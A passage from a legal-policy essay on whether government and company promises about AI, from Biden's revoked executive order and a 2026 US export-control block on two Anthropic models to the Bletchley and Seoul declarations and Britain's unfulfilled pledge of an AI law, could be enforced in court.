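Trump revoked the order within hours of taking office. It is one of 78 presidential actions listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), Executive Order 14148. In the opening section, Trump criticised his predecessor's policies on diversity, the border and the climate, but did not mention AI. Three days later he issued Executive Order 14179, which made it US policy to sustain American dominance in AI.

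### Why the president need not explain

An agency that dropped a major policy in this way would probably lose in court. Its officials would have to show that they had considered the policy itself, and a general complaint about the previous administration would hardly be enough.

The president is exempt from this requirement. Massachusetts lost a seat in the House of Representatives after the 1990 census because of how the Commerce Department had counted military personnel overseas, and it sued under the APA. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the final decision belonged to the president, who reports the figures to Congress, and that the president is not an "agency" under the Act. The Act's definition of "agency" does not mention the president, and the Court, out of respect for the separation of powers, would not treat that omission as permission to review the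 president's reasoning.

People can still challenge an executive order that violates the Constitution or exceeds the president's powers, usually by suing the officials who carry it out. In one such case, in 1952, the Supreme Court stopped Harry Truman's Commerce Secretary from seizing the country's steel mills. A similar suit would not succeed against the revocation of Order 14110, because no statute had required Biden to issue the order and presidents can revoke their predecessors' executive orders.

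The exemption does not cover agencies acting on a president's instructions. On the day he revoked Order 14110 in January 2025, Trump also told agencies to stop issuing permits for wind farms pending a review. A group of states sued, and in December 2025 a federal judge in Massachusetts set the halt aside as arbitrary. The agencies had conceded that the president's direction was the only reason they had considered. The case suggests that an agency repealing its own measures under Order 14110 would need to give reasons beyond the revocation.

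### What happened to the agencies' measures

In Order 14148, Trump told two of his advisers to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and have those actions rescinded, replaced or amended as appropriate. The new order did not itself cancel all of them. What happened to each measure depended largely on whether it had another legal basis.

| Measure | Other legal basis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
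| Reports on the largest models and computing clusters | The Defense Production Act, but only once a president or agency uses it | Lapsed; the Commerce Department had proposed a permanent rule in September 2024 but had not completed it |
| Budget office memoranda on federal agencies' own use of AI | Statutes of 2020 and 2022 that require such guidance | Replaced in April 2025 |
| Patent Office guidance on inventions made with AI | The office's ordinary powers over patents | Replaced in November 2025 |
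| AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department | The department's powers to develop standards | Renamed in June 2025, with more emphasis on national security and competition |
| Voluntary framework for managing AI risks, published in January 2023 | A statute that predates the order | Survived |

The budget office's new memoranda kept more of the old approach than Trump's criticism of it might suggest. Agencies still had to appoint chief AI officers, publish lists of how they used AI, and take minimum precautions with systems that could seriously affect people's rights or safety. Congress had required the office to issue guidance, so it could not withdraw the old memoranda without replacing them.

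Biden's order had also amended Executive Order 13694 of 2015, in which Barack Obama declared a national emergency over cyberattacks. In a March 2025 letter to the Speaker of the House, Trump reported that this emergency remained in effect. It gave him useful powers to deal with foreign hackers, and he had no reason to end it.

### Three possible claimants

Suppose a developer had hired staff to run safety tests and prepare reports for the Commerce Department. The order imposed that cost without promising the developer anything in return, and Trump's revocation made the spending unnecessary. The solar companies in Britain, by contrast, had spent their money to earn a subsidy. The developer also had no contract like those that supported the claims in *Winstar*, and under *Richmond* it could not get compensation from the Treasury without a statute.

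A company that sold testing services to developers would have a more sympathetic case, because it lost customers when the duty ended. It would still need an agency decision to challenge. The Commerce Department never completed its reporting rule, so it had no repeal to explain. If the rule had been final, the department would have had to consider the company's investment before repealing the rule. But the duty lasted less than 15 months, far short of the decades of reliance in *Encino*.

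A civil-rights group would struggle even to get into court. Federal courts hear only claimants who have suffered a concrete injury, and in 2024 the Supreme Court held that an organisation cannot create one by spending money to oppose a policy. The group could look for a member whom an automated system had harmed, but that person could not enforce Biden's instructions to agencies on discrimination, because the order's closing clause bars enforcement and the instructions have been rescinded.

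The group would do better to rely on civil-rights statutes. In 2024, as Biden had instructed, the housing department issued guidance on how the Fair Housing Act applies to software that screens tenants. If that guidance is withdrawn, a rejected tenant can still sue the landlord under the Act, but without a helpful official statement of what the Act means. The group could also challenge an agency for withdrawing guidance without a proper explanation, although after *Wages* it is unclear whether the doctrine requiring that explanation covers guidance at all.

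A foreign government might have planned its own AI testing on the assumption that American developers would keep reporting to Washington. In a US court, it would face the same closing clause and exemption for the president. Under international law, it would have to show that the United States had intended to bind itself. That would be harder to show than in *Nuclear Tests*, where France had given public assurances about a dispute with other states, because Biden was instructing his own officials, under domestic powers, in a document that any successor could revoke. The foreign government would also struggle to find a court to hear its claim, since the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s.

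### A promise not to license AI models

In June 2026, a developer found that it needed a licence from Trump's Commerce Department, although Trump had declined to create a licensing system for AI.

On 2 June he signed the order, titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave officials 60 days to design a "voluntary framework" under which developers could let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. According to section 3(c), nothing in that section "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, criticised the order for relying on broad executive discretion and avoiding the ordinary rulemaking process.

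Ten days later the Commerce Department sent a letter ordering Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). This included foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably tell its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours.

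The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs an export licence. The letter takes effect at once, without public consultation. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could let the model be used as a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and exposed only minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

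*The Fable Fiasco*, published by the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, argued that this was exactly the mandatory preclearance that Trump had disclaimed. That fairly describes the effect on Anthropic, but it reads more into section 3(c) than it says. Trump said only that section 3 did not authorise a licensing requirement, not that no official would ever require a licence, and the Commerce Department relied on export-control law instead. Section 5(a) also preserved agencies' existing statutory powers. An English judge applying the *MFK* test would probably reject a claim at this stage, because the promise was not clear and unqualified.

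Even a clearer promise would have been difficult to enforce. Under its standard closing clause, the order creates no enforceable rights, and under *Franklin* no court could review the president's reasons for departing from it. Anthropic would also have struggled to show that it had seriously relied, within ten days, on a framework that officials had not yet designed.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is another obstacle to a claim against the Commerce Department. It exempts most decisions made under it from the APA's rules on judicial review, so a developer could not directly use the change-in-position doctrine. The exemption matters because the department's explanation looks weak. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied the restriction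 to all foreign nationals. It did not explain which military uses it had in mind.

The department's earlier statements would have given a developer a better argument than the June order. In 2016 it had explained that potential access to technology alone did not count as a "release", the event that makes sharing technology with a foreigner an export. It had also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Someone who types a question into Fable receives an answer but never sees the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The government can reply that users may copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers, a method called distillation. But the *Harvard Law Review* notes that executable software is exempt from the rule on sharing technology with foreigners inside the United States, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from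 it.

If the APA did apply, those statements could count as an existing policy that the department had to acknowledge changing. The department had also announced in May 2025 that it would rescind a Biden-era rule controlling AI exports, saying the rule would have "stifled American innovation". Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called the new order's breadth unprecedented and contrasted it with this earlier hands-off approach. After *Wages*, however, a general attitude to regulation is a poor basis for a claim, because a developer that expected the government to leave it alone had only a belief about how officials would use their discretion.

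The remaining argument is that the department exceeded its powers. Courts can consider this without the APA, but the Supreme Court said in 2025 that such claims rarely succeed, because the agency must have clearly gone beyond what Congress allowed. Legion LegalTech, which had built its product on Fable, sued on 23 June. It alleged "existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), and asked the court to cancel the order. It relied on its contractual right to use the model and on the limits of the export-control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), so it did not need to prove that Trump had promised anything.

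The government relented before any court settled the question. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* describes how the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, let a list of trusted partners use Mythos without a licence in late June. Access to both models returned on 1 July. This probably weakened Legion's request for an order against the government, because courts are reluctant to rule on a restriction that has ended. The government could therefore withdraw a model for almost three weeks with little risk of a court ruling against it.

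An English court would also have been slow to interfere in a national security matter, but after *GCHQ* it would have required evidence that security was the real reason. In July the head of the department's export-control bureau told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). A decision that no other agency has reviewed is harder to accept on trust.

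Officials reportedly completed the voluntary framework in August 2026 but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called it voluntary "in name only", since developers now know what the government can do if they refuse. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out in October that the public still did not know which models the framework covered. Secrecy also makes the rule in *Accardi* hard to use. A developer that could read the framework might at least argue that officials had to follow their own procedure, although courts apply the rule more readily to formal regulations than to voluntary arrangements. Congress could give developers firmer protection by putting the procedure in a statute. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* discusses one such bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would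 require transparency, independent audits and security testing for the most advanced systems.

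## The Bletchley and Seoul declarations under each test

In November 2023, governments issued a joint declaration at the first international summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park in England. They agreed three more texts at a second summit in Seoul in May 2024. All four are non-binding, but *Teoh* and *Nuclear Tests* leave open whether a court could use them.

### Who agreed to what

At Bletchley, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). New Zealand joined in October 2024.

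The Seoul texts had different supporters. According to *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Government, 2024), the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to the Seoul Declaration and its annexed Statement of Intent on the science of AI safety on 21 May. The ten were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative agreed to the longer Seoul Ministerial Statement. Brazil, China and Ireland had joined the Bletchley Declaration but did not join the Ministerial Statement, although China sent representatives to Seoul, according to the press release *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (UK government, 2024).

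Most of the clauses express beliefs or aims. A few come closer to a specific undertaking.

| Text | Beliefs | Aims | Closest to an undertaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | "affirm" that AI should be safe; "recognise" that countries should consider proportionate regulation | "resolve to work together"; "resolve to intensify and sustain" cooperation | "resolve to support" an international network of research on frontier AI safety |
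| Seoul Declaration | "recognize" that safety, innovation and inclusivity are connected | "strive to promote" cooperation on research; "aim to strengthen" cooperation on governance | "will actively include" a wide range of international stakeholders in conversations about AI governance |
| Seoul Statement of Intent | "acknowledge" the need for reliable evidence | "intend to coordinate" research efforts | None; governments "articulate" an ambition to develop a network |
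| Seoul Ministerial Statement | "recognize" their role in establishing frameworks for managing risks | "aim towards" compatible safety work; "seek to promote" shared benefits | "plan to collaborate" on defining severe risks; "are committed to" promoting AI education |

The Ministerial Statement uses its firmest wording for its vaguest aims. Ministers "are committed" to AI education and to an environment that favours innovation, which hardly any government would oppose. They only "plan" to do the work that an outsider could check, such as sharing datasets for evaluating models or identifying the level at which a model's risks would be severe. They hoped to have proposals on those risk levels ready before the next summit, in France.

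### Clarity in an English court

An English court would ask whether any of these clauses is clear, unambiguous and unqualified. British ministers had authority to speak for the government, so a claimant would avoid the problem Heathrow Hub had with the Airports Commission.

At Bletchley, governments resolved to support a research network that "encompasses and complements" existing collaboration. The text sets no minimum level of support, so a government could point to projects it was already funding to show it had complied. The clause on national policies for managing risk is weaker still, because governments agreed to collaborate "as appropriate" and recognised that their approaches might differ.

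The Ministerial Statement's clause on severe risks comes closest to an assurance in content, since it has a definite subject and a date. But a plan states a current intention, which is not an assurance, as with the closing date in *Solar Century*. Ministers at Seoul attached their date to an "ambition" to develop proposals, which allows for failure.

The Seoul Declaration's "will actively include" is the wording closest to an ordinary promise, and no "as appropriate" follows it. But nobody could tell when a government had broken this commitment, because ministers who left a particular university or charity out of their discussions could still have included a wide range of others.

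The clauses also describe joint work. Twenty-seven countries planned to work on risk thresholds together and did not divide the work among themselves, so a judge in London could not easily say which part British ministers had failed to do.

A claimant might have a stronger case relying on what the British government told its own public. In its press release on the Seoul summit, the government said countries had "committed to working with companies to implement appropriate safeguards". In the Ministerial Statement, however, ministers only "acknowledge the necessity" of preventing misuse, including by working with companies in this way. The press release is firmer, but it reports an agreement that anyone could read, so after *Solar Century* a court would probably hold the claimant to the Statement's weaker wording.

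The British government also published the Bletchley Declaration on its website as a "policy paper". After the Heathrow climate case, that label would not be enough to bring the declaration under a statute requiring ministers to consider government policy, because the text would still have to pass the same test of clarity.

### A promised procedure

The Seoul Declaration's clause on stakeholders is the most promising basis for a procedural expectation because it is the only one that offers outsiders a part in a process. Like the promise that Greenpeace relied on, it is not very precise. But that promise concerned one decision, on nuclear power, whereas the Seoul clause refers to conversations about AI governance in general, so a claimant could not identify a decision that should have been delayed until those conversations had taken place.

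It is also unclear whom the governments meant to include. The clause begins by recognising that AI will affect all states, which suggests that they were thinking mainly of countries that did not attend. Earlier in the same paragraph they affirmed the importance of working with civil society, but that is far from offering anyone a hearing.

Past practice adds little. In a written statement that UK Parliament published after the Bletchley summit, ministers said they had gathered views from hundreds of British stakeholders beforehand. One exercise does not compare with the decades of consultation with unions at GCHQ.

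### The treaty argument in Australia

Australia joined all four texts. To use the argument in *Teoh*, a claimant would have to show that the government had told Australians it would follow them.

The audience is the easier part to show, because the Australian government put the Seoul texts on its own website with an introduction for the public. But it described the Seoul Declaration there as confirming "a shared understanding of the opportunities and risks" of AI. A reader would reasonably conclude that governments agreed about AI, not that Australian officials would now decide cases differently.

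One clause of the Ministerial Statement refers to binding law. In it, ministers affirmed the importance of acting consistently with the treaties on chemical and biological weapons and with international human rights law. They added "in accordance with each state's obligations", so the clause does not change those obligations. Anyone who could benefit from one of the treaties would rely on the treaty itself.

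It is also hard to think of a decision about a particular person that any of these clauses governs, and Australian judges have moved away from *Teoh* anyway. The declarations fall further short of the Australian test than of the English one.

### Intention to be bound between states

Another government could try to argue that Britain or the United States had bound itself under international law. None of the texts contains a clause denying legal effect, so an international court would have to infer whether the governments intended to be bound. Almost all the evidence suggests that they did not. The texts have no provisions on ratification, entry into force, withdrawal or disputes. Their subject is broad, and most of their verbs are ones that the judges in *Bolivia v Chile* treated as political. In the written statement after Bletchley, British ministers described the declaration as an initial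 mutual understanding.

Governments were also able to make a treaty on AI if they wanted one. The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states that promotes human rights, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024, less than four months after the Seoul summit. The UK, the US and the EU signed it that day. Pasqua's *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance* traces how years of non-binding guidance shaped the convention. States that negotiated both a binding and a non-binding text on AI in the same year presumably understood the difference between them.

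The Seoul ministers' wording would also weaken a claim in estoppel. Suppose a small country gave up building its own tests for AI models because the ministers had said they planned to share evaluation datasets. Its loss would be real, but the ministers had planned to share the data "as appropriate", and a government that relies on those words has accepted that the other side will decide what is appropriate.

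### What governments did at later summits

At the third summit, in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries and organisations, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the UK did not. The British government said that the statement gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

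A government's refusal to sign a declaration could suggest that it takes signing seriously, but it doesn't imply that the government expected the declaration to be used against it in court. Ministers may refuse because opponents and journalists could quote the declaration back at them, or because they dislike its content.

The American position on the earlier texts is more informative. Before the Paris summit, Donald Trump revoked the order through which Biden had pursued much of the same agenda at home. Yet the British government still listed the US as a Bletchley participant when it updated the page on 13 February 2025, two days after the summit ended. A country that has changed its policy can stop acting on a declaration of this kind without withdrawing from it.

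The United States and China both endorsed a declaration in New Delhi in February 2026. ThePrint's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact adopted* (2026) lists the UK and France among the 88 countries and international organisations behind it, while CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* puts the total at 91. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) calls the agreement nonbinding and the week "thinner on binding commitments" than on investment. The Council of the European Union (2026) circulated a revised draft whose conclusion referred to "voluntary and non-binding guidelines and principles", which is more explicit than anything in the Bletchley or Seoul texts.

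Later conduct is only indirect evidence of what governments intended in 2023 and 2024, particularly where the party in power has changed. But it is consistent with the wording of the earlier texts, and nothing in it would help a claimant.

### The companies' commitments at Seoul

The clearest promise at Seoul came from sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Samsung and China's Zhipu, which agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments announced by the British and South Korean governments. Each company agreed to publish a framework describing how it would measure severe risks and which it would consider intolerable. According to the UK government, the companies also committed in extreme cases to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not reduce the risks enough.

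The companies' Seoul commitments are not government pledges, though people often group them with the declarations. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI governance documents, classes them as a private-sector proposal. In the Seoul Declaration, leaders only "note" them. Legitimate expectation applies to public bodies, so it gives no remedy against a company such as OpenAI. A customer or investor misled by a company might instead have a claim under contract or consumer law.

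The promise is also less absolute than the headline suggests. In the numbered paragraphs reproduced in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, the companies say they will continue with a risky model only if "they assess" that the remaining risks are below their thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether the risks fall below them.

The companies were supposed to publish their frameworks before the Paris summit. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found in March 2025 that four more companies had joined the original 16 and that 12 companies had published a policy. So at least eight of the 20 had missed the deadline.

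An earlier set of promises, which companies gave the White House from 2023, had similarly mixed results. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the eight commitments. The average was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was only 17%. The study counted only what companies had disclosed by the end of 2024, so a company that guarded its weights well but disclosed nothing about it would score zero on that commitment. The figures therefore measure openness better than compliance. This limitation also supports the paper's main recommendations, that commitments should be precise, aimed at the right companies, and open to public checking.

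### Britain's promise of an AI law

The Labour Party made a firmer promise at home than British ministers did at either summit. Its 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", according to LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). After Labour won the election, the new government said in that July's King's Speech, which sets out a government's legislative plans, that it would seek to establish appropriate legislation for developers of the most powerful models.

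A court would not enforce either version. Labour wrote the manifesto in opposition, so that version has the same defect as Tony Blair's letter about school places in *Begbie*. The King's Speech came from a government with full authority, but its promise to "seek" to find "appropriate" legislation left ministers wide discretion. Neither version set a date. Even if both had been perfectly clear, *Wheeler* would prevent a judge from ordering ministers to introduce a bill.

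Andy Burnham has since become Prime Minister, but he leads the same party and there has been no general election since the manifesto. Ministers therefore cannot use the common excuse for breaking a promise, that voters chose a different policy. It is fair to criticise them politically on this ground, but it would make no difference to the legal result.

By December 2025, LabourList was complaining that the government had still not introduced a bill. In June 2026 a member of the House of Lords pressed ministers on why they were legislating on cybersecurity but hesitating over AI safety, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026). That autumn the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability) because it lacked the energy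 and data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a lawyer who thought Narayan was overstating the position. Copyright owners may sue a developer that trains a model on their material without a licence, but that does not amount to a ban.

On 12 October Narayan made a new pledge in the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026): "We will legislate wherever necessary." The minister decides what is necessary, so a minister who never legislated could say that he had kept his word. Narayan's statement to Parliament the same day, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), was more specific but committed the government to less. He said it was "considering" how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before the House of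 Lords, could deal with AI-driven cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems, for example through reports of near misses.

The government then proposed a new clause for that bill. The opinion article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) says the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passes it, ministers could claim to have kept part of the 2024 promise, although a power to inspect does not itself set rules for what developers must do.

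In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that the UK had no legislative framework for frontier AI. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), identifies ten gaps, including the lack of any statutory power to obtain access to models, any duty on companies to report incidents, or any power to stop a release. These gaps do not breach the Seoul Ministerial Statement, though they look embarrassing beside it. Britain recognised in the statement its role in establishing frameworks for managing the risks of frontier models, but it did not promise to perform that role, and a framework need not be a statute.

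On 6 December 2026, the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new law on frontier AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* that he told the BBC Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it acted alone, and that he opposed a legal duty to have models independently tested before release. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law. More than two years after the manifesto, the government had not produced the promised bill.

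If a court reached the question, Reynolds's reason would probably be good enough. It concerns foreign companies, national security and relations with the United States, and in *Finucane* the UK Supreme Court asked little more than whether such reasons were genuine. The reason is more open to dispute as policy. The AI Security Institute, the British body that tests advanced models, already depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, and the committee pointed out that this does not guarantee access before release. A developer could therefore deny the institute access whether or not Britain passed a law. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, replied to Reynolds that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

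### A pledge that would pass

A British government that wanted to make an enforceable promise about AI could do so without a statute or a treaty. It would have to promise a procedure, and write it much more tightly than anything in the Seoul Declaration. Here is a hypothetical example about the AI Security Institute:

> The minister responsible for the AI Security Institute will consult the Royal Society, the Royal Academy of Engineering and the Ada Lovelace Institute before deciding whether to close it or to end its testing of AI models before release. The consultation will last at least 12 weeks and will cover whether to take either step, as well as how. The minister will publish the proposal, the reasons for it and the expected saving at the start, and a reply to the main points in the responses with the decision. The minister may shorten the consultation only if national security requires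 it, and will then give the three bodies written reasons. The minister will give them six months' notice before withdrawing this undertaking.

This promise comes from one office-holder, whereas eleven leaders jointly made the Seoul Declaration. A claimant would know whom to sue, and the promise would survive even if a reshuffle moved the institute to another department.

Three named bodies replace the "wide range" of stakeholders. Courts are more willing to protect a small group, as they were with the Hong Kong residents who received postcards. The bodies would also have standing without proving that they represent the public.

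Under the promise, any decision to close the institute or end its testing has to wait. The promise covers testing because a minister could otherwise keep the institute's name and abandon its work. It also requires the minister to consult on whether to take either step. Without that requirement, a minister could decide on closure first and then consult only on what to do with the staff, the kind of narrow consultation the Martins complained of.

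The requirement to publish reasons and figures addresses the main fault in the *Greenpeace* consultation. The published reply serves the purpose Wang and colleagues had in mind, because anyone could check whether the minister had dealt with the responses.

The promise includes an exception for national security, even though a promise has to be unqualified, because the courts would let the government plead security anyway, as they did in *GCHQ*. A narrow exception with a duty to give reasons takes little from the claimant and leaves the rest of the promise intact. Its final sentence prevents a minister from withdrawing the promise and closing the institute the next day.

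The promise is enforceable because it does not guarantee that the institute will stay open. A judge could hold the minister to it without deciding how much Britain should spend on testing AI. The promise also doesn't require a bill, since the government set up the institute without an Act and could close it without one. A statute abolishing the institute would override the promise.

Canadian law would also allow this kind of claim, because the claim concerns procedure, which is all that Canadian law protects. In Australia, the three bodies could rely on the minister's statement about the power in question, as the offender did in *Haoucher*, and say that they had lost a real chance to argue. An American court would probably want the procedure to be in a formal regulation. Other governments could not rely on the promise, because the minister did not address it to them. For them to do so, the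 Prime Minister would have to declare publicly that Britain undertakes to give other states notice before it stops testing. Giving notice, like ending France's atmospheric nuclear tests, is a definite act that one state can carry out alone.

Even if the three bodies won on every point, they would get only a proper consultation, and a court might refuse them that if consultation would have made no difference.

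### Whether enforceable wording would put governments off

One objection to enforceable declarations is that governments would refuse to sign them. K4DD's *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025), from a British research programme on development and diplomacy, argues that non-binding agreements attract more participants because they have "no built-in cost for non-compliance", and that governments can adopt and adapt them faster. The summits give this some support, since the United States and China both endorsed the loose texts at Bletchley and New Delhi. Neither seems likely to agree at short notice to let judges supervise its AI policy, and a declaration without them would have little bearing on the companies that build the most powerful models.

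Vague promises can still lead to action. In November 2024, AI safety institutes from nine countries and the EU launched an international network of the kind leaders had called an ambition at Seoul, although they had no legal duty to do so. Pasqua adds that soft commitments often become law later, as when the EU based its AI Act partly on ethics guidelines from 2019. Those guidelines might not have existed if negotiators had insisted on binding words at the start.

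But the United States and the UK refused to sign the Paris statement even though it was non-binding, which counts against the view that enforceability is what deters governments. Non-binding wording will not win over a government that dislikes the content. A large number of signatures also means less when signing commits nobody to anything, so some of what the objection seeks to protect is worth little.

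The objection is strongest for promises between states and much weaker for a promise a government makes at home. Britain could adopt the model pledge without anyone else's agreement. The pledge would place no new duties on foreign developers, so Reynolds's fear of losing access to their models would not apply. Ministers would be deterred by losing their own freedom to close the institute quietly. Some would no doubt prefer to keep that freedom, or would add a disclaimer like the one Heathrow Hub signed. The public would then at least know how far it could rely on the promise.

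Governments could also use both kinds of text, making a broad declaration at the summit and each giving narrower undertakings at home. Burnham has said he will use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to develop a global code on AI in 2027. The Commons committee is already taking evidence on a stronger measure, a convention on AI safety that would bind the states that ratified it.
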